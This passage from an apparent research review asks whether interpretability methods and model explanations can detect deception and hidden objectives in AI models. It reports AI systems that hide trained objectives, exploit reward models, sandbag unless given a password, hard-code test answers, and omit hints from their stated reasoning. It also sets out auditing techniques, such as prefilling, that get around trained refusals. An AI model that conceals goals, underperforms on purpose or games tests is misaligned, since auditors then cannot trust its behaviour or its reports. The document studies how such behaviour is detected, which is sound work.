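*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the field's criteria single out one explanation. It studies two strategies. A circuit-first search looks for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then works out what the neurons in that part compute. An algorithm-first search starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for places in the network that behave like its intermediate steps.

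They used networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build this function from simpler logical steps in many ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. A mechanistic explanation should establish which steps the network uses and where in the network they happen.

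The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that made no errors when Méloux and colleagues removed the rest of the network. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 ways to assign logical steps to its neurons that fitted their activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. In the algorithm-first search, they tested only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

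Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the count, but only up to about four functions.

Some of these differences would not matter to an auditor. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A bank checking whether its chatbot reads the price list may not care which neurons hold the price, but it would care if the explanations described different algorithms, as many of these did.

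Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, several can be acceptable if each one helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but predict the same results. The pragmatic view suits a developer who wants to stop a known bad behaviour and can check that it has stopped. It is less suitable for an auditor looking for a hidden objective, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input may give different predictions on untested ones.

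Simplicity could not single out one explanation in these experiments. Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally intractable in general, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that an explanation give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out.

These were toy networks, and the evidence from language models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. When they do, the disagreement between them is fairly harmless.

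*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that an analyst has to make when looking for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The study examined explanations that companies file with regulators. A company that put a circuit into its technical documentation under the AI Act could therefore follow accepted practice and still file a different explanation than another competent analyst would have.

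### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to compare a network with an algorithm. On this view, an algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. A network sees two shapes and two faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One natural algorithm decides whether the shapes match, decides whether the faces match, and compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher can:

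1. Run it on an input where both pairs match, so that the right answer is "yes".
2. Run it on an input where the shapes differ, and record the activations that supposedly represent "the shapes differ".
3. Run the first input again with those activations swapped in.
4. Check that the answer changes to "no", as it would if someone changed that one step of the algorithm.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree.

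A step like "the shapes match" rarely has neurons to itself. Researchers therefore train an *alignment map*, a reversible function *φ* that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the step. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations for the two inputs, the swap produces

$$h'=\varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(h_1)\ \text{with the step's coordinates taken from}\ \varphi(h_2)\bigr)$$

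Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on this task in which researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but rotating the coordinates was enough to reveal it.

A rotation is a very simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm then fits any network that gives the same answers, under four further assumptions:

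- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite.
- No layer loses the information that distinguishes one input from another.
- Some pattern of activations at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

These assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. The result holds because every input produces a unique pattern of activations. A complicated enough map can identify the inputs from these patterns, compute the algorithm's output after the swap itself, and choose activations that make the network produce that output.

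An unrestricted test passes every algorithm that produces the right outputs, so it cannot distinguish between mechanisms any better than SHAP can, even though the examiner has access to every weight.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. A complicated map matched the model perfectly to an algorithm for this task even when the model's weights were random and the model had learned nothing. However, the match broke down when the test sentences used names that weren't used to train the map. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can therefore expose some of these false matches.

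### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only once training was complete, as it should in a good test. But Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map could miss. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

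Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, even if the map between them is very contrived. They argue that a good *explanation* should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. The map should pick out structures that the network relies on. This standard suits an auditor, who mainly wants to know about behaviour that nobody has tested. It doesn't provide a proof, because a map that has worked on every new input so far may still fail on the next.

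Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but connects it to nothing, so the model's behaviour does not change. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping in activations from a sentence about a woman would then change "is" to "are", which would wrongly suggest that the model chooses verbs by gender.

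They call this a parasite feature. It links a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions are clear enough, and they found parasite features in real models without adding any neurons.

One example was in Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers had suggested that the model might add two-digit numbers as schoolchildren do, by keeping track of whether to carry a one. The trained map seemed to confirm this, because swapping the supposed "carry" changed the tens digit as expected. But deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence against the carry explanation.

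The same error could produce a false accusation of deception. A chatbot may well have one direction that separates regulators from customers and another that makes its answers less honest. An examiner who linked the two could make a chatbot that is honest with everyone appear to lie to regulators. *Parasite Features* suggests checking where ordinary inputs fall before anyone intervenes. If the feature is genuine, they already fall in the region of activations that produces the matching output. In the parasitic cases, both kinds of input fell in a region where the output did not change.

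### Showing that a mechanism is present or absent

An auditor who claims that a model contains a mechanism for deception needs to find one and test it well, but claiming that there is none requires ruling out every possible one. Finding an honest mechanism is not enough, because the model may also contain a deceptive one.

The lending model approves applicants who have enough income, and also anyone whose application contains a rare trigger. Suppose an examiner finds a circuit that uses only income. The circuit disagrees with the full model only about applicants who have the trigger but not enough income, who make up one in 2,000. It therefore reproduces 99.95% of decisions, and a test on 1,000 random applications would have a 61% chance of showing no disagreement. The examiner would have found a real circuit, but would be wrong to conclude that it accounts for all of the model's decisions.

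White-box access helps here because an examiner can see the trigger's connection to the output in the weights, even if no application has ever contained the trigger. But this works only if the examiner looks at what the circuit leaves out. That takes a moment in a model with two inputs, while in a large language model the circuit might leave out billions of weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler example. A network copies its input to two internal components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. An examiner who prefers the smallest circuit will report one and miss the other. If the output were harmful, removing A would not stop it, because B would still produce it.

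The examiner can discover the second route by setting A to 0 in the full network when the input is 1, because the output stays at 1 although the circuit with only A predicts 0. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that disabling components one at a time misses parallel routes like these, because when one is disabled, the other still works. Starting from a disrupted network and restoring components one at a time finds parallel routes, but misses most of a mechanism whose parts all have to work together. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 100 components have more than 10^30 subsets.

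Proving that a network contains no deceptive mechanism requires a complete account of the network, or at least a proven limit on what the unexplained part can do, because the mechanism could be in that part. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours can be undetectable in principle, for certain models even with white-box access.

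### Formal guarantees and the models they cover

If a user specifies a range of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, software called a neural network verifier can sometimes prove that no input in the range leads to an unsafe output. The user doesn't have to understand the network's mechanism, because the calculation covers the whole network. However, verifiers work poorly on large models. The user also has to define the unsafe outputs mathematically, which is much easier for a misread road sign than for a misleading answer.

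Several groups have used verifiers and other proof methods to check mechanistic explanations:

| Work | Model | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Small transformer that finds the largest of a few numbers | A minimum accuracy for the model |
| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | A circuit stays close to the network under any small change to given images |
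| Somani | Modified model the size of GPT-2 | A circuit chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2, one layer at a time | A limit on a sparse autoencoder's error near a given sentence |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | Artificial transformer with up to four layers | How attention behaves near a given input |
| *BlockCert* | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | A limit on total error, if the measured error of each block is right |

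In the earliest of these, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) into proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a shorter proof usually gives a looser bound. A good explanation allows a proof to be both shorter and tighter, so the proof also tests the explanation. The main obstacle was small leftover terms in the weights with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for the worst effect each could have, and these allowances compound.

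*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that a circuit can match the full model on sample images but stop matching it when those images change slightly. The study searched for circuits in image classifiers, either by testing agreement with the model on sample images or by using a verifier to prove agreement for every small change to those images. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from ordinary testing held up across all such changes. All of the verified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, but they took much longer to find. On one standard set of images, finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

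To verify a circuit in a larger model, Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, first changed the model by simplifying its components, replacing some attention heads with short programs and adjusting the result. The verified circuit has only three connections, but it belongs to the rebuilt model, not the original. Somani states that the proof does not rule out redundant mechanisms. This limit matters because in an earlier experiment, after Somani installed programs in a model with about 8,000 parameters and retrained it, the model performed well again but had learned to bypass them.

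Sparse autoencoders add another source of error, because researchers interpret the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the model's own activations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concern biological culture. When a word is replaced with a synonym, the top features concern workplace culture instead, so an auditor who relied on them would miss the danger.

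Ladner and Althoff retrained an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, which reduced the provable limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that a feature would survive such rewording for only two or three of the top 20 features. The autoencoder may not be the only cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next token in 21% of cases.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and *BlockCert* (2025) try to extend guarantees across several layers. *BlockCert* covers the largest model in the table by splitting it into blocks and adding up their errors, giving more weight to errors that later blocks could amplify. A computer has checked the proof of this rule, but the block errors are measured, so an unusual input could produce larger ones.

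None of these guarantees concerns deception, and most apply only near particular inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds that the methods of Gross and Hadad and their colleagues certify behaviour but do not identify a unique true circuit. This matters less for safety than for science, because a proof that a model never behaves in a certain way would be valuable whichever circuit was responsible.

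An estimate might also be useful when a proof isn't feasible. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, describes a way to calculate a simple network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For wide networks, this takes much less computation than sampling. A similar method for trained models might estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs before anyone has observed it, which could spare an auditor billions of tests. So far the method works on networks with random weights, which have not been trained and so have no learned behaviour to audit.

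## Experiments on whether explanations from outside expose planted faults

The theorems about uninformative explanations mostly concern worst cases, and real faults may be easier to find. To measure how explanations perform in practice, researchers plant a known fault in a model and check whether the explanations reveal it. Most of these faults resemble accidental flaws, such as a classifier's reliance on the background of a photograph. The results are still relevant to deception, because a method that fails to reveal a model's reliance on a sticker in a photograph is unlikely to reveal a concealed goal.

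### Planted faults in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to classify the pictures by background. When they showed it a background with no animal, it chose the label paired with that background 97% of the time.

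They then ran 15 attribution methods on it. Only LIME and Kernel SHAP were model-agnostic, and the other 13 used gradients or passed scores back through the layers. An ideal explanation would put all the importance on the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, scores against a relaxed version of this ideal ranged from 0.78 (Kernel SHAP) to 0.98 (VarGrad, a gradient method), and LIME scored 0.88. VarGrad scored only 0.075 against the strict version, so the ranking depends heavily on how the ideal is defined. Even so, most of the methods highlighted the background.

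The explanation methods did worse on other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the explanation for a mislabelled image looked much the same as it did when the label was right. Explanations from several methods that pass scores back through the network's layers barely changed even after the researchers reset the upper layers to random values. Those methods need white-box access, so such access evidently doesn't guarantee that an explanation depends on what the network has learned.

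In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers, using explanations from three gradient methods. On a five-point scale, their median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because those models made visibly wrong predictions, which a model with a hidden objective might never do.

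The researchers in this experiment knew that the background was the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the examiner doesn't know what the problem is. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a signal to the images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class.

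None of the six methods tested was model-agnostic. Four were gradient-based attribution methods. The fifth, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance, and the sixth ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction.

When the examiner looked at hand X-rays with the tag, the attributions highlighted it for faulty models (similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81), but also for sound models that ignored it (0.46 to 0.61). On the dog photographs, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). No attribution method reliably revealed the blur.

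An examiner who does not suspect a tag may have only images without one. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four attribution methods gave fairly different results for the faulty and the sound model. This difference could help an examiner who had a sound model for comparison, but examiners rarely do, and no attribution can highlight a tag that is not in the image. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals.

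The 2022 study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and warned only some of them about possible planted signals. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
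| SmoothGrad (gradients) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every type of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. This was a statistically significant improvement, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers, which are closer to a hidden objective because the model behaves normally without them. They trained an image classifier to respond wrongly to 12 triggers, including pasted-in patches, visual styles and everyday objects such as forks. When they pasted a smiley emoji into any picture, the classifier answered "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

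The first experiment tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch, so the examiner already had the evidence that is hardest to get. Six of the methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, needed only queries to the model, and ten used gradients. The baseline was a simple edge detector, which outlines shapes and uses no information about the model. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently located the patch better than the edge detector. LIME did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

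Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that do not need an image containing the trigger. These tools instead use the network's internals to construct or select images that produce a given output. The researchers showed the resulting images to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool raised people's accuracy above 50%. None worked when the trigger was a visual style. Images based on neurons inside the network helped less than images based on its output for the planted label.

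This test was also easier than a real audit. The tools searched for whatever would produce the planted label, such as "bullfrog", whereas an auditor who had no particular label in mind would have to consider 1,000 of them.

### When the maker supplies the explanation

The researchers in these experiments wanted the explanations to work. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this cooperative situation with one in which the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused.

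A bank may be able to avoid a challenge without lying. Bordt and colleagues used four standard methods to explain one model's prediction for one person and got clearly different answers. For example, SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest score to the ninth. They argue that a complicated model has no uniquely correct attribution, so a bank can choose the most convenient one and defend it as accepted practice.

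A supervisor could remove that choice by specifying the method and background data in advance. But as Günther and colleagues note, researchers have built models that make harmful decisions while their SHAP and LIME explanations look harmless. A reassuring SHAP report from a model's maker is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound. A worrying report deserves more weight, because the maker had no incentive to produce it.

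Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who can test the explanations would usually do better to test the decisions directly. If society is unwilling to leave the company any discretion, they see no alternative to banning black-box models for that use and requiring models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

### Language models' accounts of their own answers

The easiest outside explanation to get from a language model is its own account. Users can ask the model for its reasons after it answers, or have it write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the technique relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model works or as a safeguard.

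*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues as the foundational demonstration that language models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. In one test, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

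Later systems, called reasoning models, get special training to work through problems at length in writing. Researchers at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length does not indicate honesty. In a further experiment, a model trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

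Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training type predicted this rate better than model size did. A simple keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A bank's customer who sees only the final answer would therefore learn much less than an auditor who can read the reasoning.

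The gap between 25% and 89.9% is not a reliable measure of progress, because acknowledgement rates depend partly on how acknowledgement is judged. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young judged acknowledgement in the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one method and seventh under another.

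Reasoning can also mislead without leaving out any hint. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to be faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of cases with one type of source, Claude Sonnet's reasoning argued that the document was misinformation, and its output then departed from it. This looks responsible to a reader who doesn't know that the model was told to follow the document. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the document without saying so. An examiner could catch both failures by comparing the output with the document, without access to the model's internals. All the models in these tests are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the rates may no longer be typical.

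### Is an incomplete account a false one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. A short text cannot describe everything that happens in a network, so reasoning may omit a hint without being false.

One experiment replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, to check whether the reasoning affected the answer. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the written reasoning did affect the answer in those cases.

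They also sampled many responses to each question, reasoning that a merely incomplete account would mention the hint sooner or later. If *c* of *n* sampled responses mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* responses does so is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over questions. For hints that quoted a professor's opinion, this reached almost 90% at *k* = 16 for one small model and stayed below 50% for two others. For hints in the formatting or metadata, extra responses made little difference.

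The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only one response in eight would score about 88% at *k* = 16, and a customer normally sees one response. But the distinction is fair, and an auditor who can sample repeatedly would learn something from a single response that mentions the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, though they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

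A model's reasoning may be more reliable on hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Reasoning could therefore help expose deceptions that take a lot of planning, but steering a customer towards a more expensive account takes very little planning.

### Checking a stated reason by changing the input

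Barez and colleagues distinguish false accounts by what it takes to expose them:

| What goes wrong | Example | How an examiner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The model justifies an answer that it chose for another reason | It takes the answer from a hint and invents a calculation that leads there | Change the hint or the order of the options and watch the answer |
| The model corrects an error without saying so | It calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 | Read the reasoning closely |
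| The model uses a shortcut that it does not describe | Claude 3.5 Haiku says that it added 36 and 59 digit by digit, but it also used memorised approximate sums | Inspect the model's internals |

The first row matters most for deception, and an examiner can test it with black-box access. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends its premium account to a customer and gives frequent travel as the reason. The examiner runs the conversation again with a customer who never travels. If the chatbot still recommends the premium account, travel did not decide the recommendation. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* describes a general version of this test, in which researchers change the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. It suggests also using the test in training to make models' reasoning more faithful.

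Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments for behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second AI model flags anything unexpected. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 changes to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

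In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of a short piece of random-number code as 2 to 9, when it was 2 to 11. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. In another investigation, which is closer to deception, a model invented a file name because it was instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model reported that the file was missing.

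Karvonen and colleagues treat the agent's written explanations as fallible and rely only on the measured effects.

They used those effects to test three tools that read a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8, a capable AI model, had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and it did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them as cause and effect. The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find planted hidden behaviours, so this result doesn't show that they are useless for that purpose. They also ruled out intervening on activations in the test, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

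Outside methods therefore work well when an examiner suspects a particular factor and can vary it. Occlusion found patches by covering them, and hint tests caught false reasoning because the researchers had planted the hint. The automated system lets an examiner test more suspicions, but it investigates only behaviour that appears in its samples and that another model flags as odd. It could easily miss a chatbot that misleads one customer in 10,000, or one that always gives plausible but self-serving advice.

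Passing a test of its stated reason does not show that a model is honest either. Suppose the chatbot recommends the premium account only to frequent travellers, and only when the bank earns a commission. If the examiner changes the travel history, the recommendation changes too, so the stated reason, frequent travel, passes the test. That reason is true but incomplete, because it omits the commission. The examiner could expose the omission with one more query, but only if they think to vary the commission.

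## Experiments on finding hidden objectives with and without internal access

Looking inside the chatbot might reveal an influence, such as the commission, that its examiner never thought to ask about. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to keep a secret and another tries to discover it. The organisers know the secret, so they can tell which auditors have found it. They can also vary what the auditors are allowed to see.

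The black-box methods in these games are mostly ways of prompting a language model until its output reveals a clue. The main games don't test SHAP or LIME. They compare internal access with skilled questioning, so a win for black-box methods provides little evidence about the explanations that supervisors name.

### The reward-model game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known game, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of earning high scores from reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. A language model can earn high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. They first trained the model on invented documents describing such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It then exploited others it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired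 a general aim and not just specific habits. They also trained it not to admit any of this.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

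The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot be credited to interpretability alone. The training data contained documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit, and a team that suspected something of the kind could search for them. To separate the two advantages, the organisers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill or luck. With a real model, an auditor could not count on finding documents in the training data that describe the hidden objective.

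The game did show that an audit can succeed against a model that denies its objective. It also produced a black-box technique that later studies adopted, in which the model writes the *user's* next message. Training usually teaches a model to hide its objective when it writes as the assistant, but the secrecy may not carry over when it writes as someone else.

### Getting around a trained refusal

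Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared such techniques with white-box ones on three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One obeys an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in three sentences, without revealing what the instruction was.
- One gives advice that fits a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender.

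The auditor was a smaller language model. It was told what type of secret to look for and received the output of one technique at a time.

Two black-box techniques worked best. In one, the auditor had the model write the user's turn. In the other, called *prefilling*, the auditor wrote the start of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and the model finished the sentence. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and on the user's gender. They did much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped noticeably.

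The white-box techniques included sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. When the auditor asked directly for the secret, these techniques did better than reading the model's answer alone for two of the three kinds of model, but worse than prefilling.

Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the secret appears in its activations during only some refusals. White-box techniques helped more reliably when the model was doing a task that used the secret. By the same logic, an auditor who wants to know whether commission influences a chatbot's advice should probably read its activations while it is recommending an account. If the auditor instead asks about commission and reads the activations during the chatbot's denial,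 they could easily find nothing.

Prefilling needs only black-box access, but ordinary chat windows do not allow it, so a bank that rents a model from a vendor might have to ask for this feature. These secrets were also fairly shallow, and Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a capable auditor might extract them through ordinary conversation.

In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained the word and gender models only on examples related to the secret. This left such obvious traces in the activations that white-box techniques were unrealistically effective on the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Readers of the earlier draft would have overrated interpretability because of how the test was set up.

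### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* repeats the comparison on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others, such as giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, appear only in particular settings.

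They made four versions of each model, 56 in all. Half learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from documents that described it. Each model then got one of two kinds of training against confessing. The milder kind used only examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stricter kind also used real confessions as examples of what to avoid.

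The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool before submitting ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour, and the agent made 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
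| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and runs them all. Without it, the three prompting techniques did not help. Much of the gain therefore came from the number and variety of the prompts.

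The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the milder training. With the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for models that had learned from documents and by 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations. The average success rate on this last group, the hardest, was 22.2%, and no white-box or black-box tool beat plain chat there by more than 2.1 points.

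Some large differences between behaviours do not show in the averages. In one easy version of a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Prefilling and text completion with the helper each led to 15 successes.

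No white-box tool helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write users' messages. This worked because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The activation-reading tools used 50 general prompts, and a model probably wouldn't represent this favouritism until someone mentioned Anthropic.

The white-box tools did poorly partly because the agent made poor use of them. On a model that cheated at programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. It also affected black-box tools, since the agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the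 runs that offered it. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a better auditor might get more out of the same activations.

### When questioning fails

Black-box auditors have done badly in other games. *Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Black-box detection failed because these models imitated weaker ones. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models further. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that five black-box prompting techniques never detected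 a narrow hidden loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favoured.

Probes on the sandbagging models' activations looked promising, but the auditors found the results hard to interpret, calibrate and validate. They did not trust the results or use them to certify anything.

### Ten answers and a hidden rule

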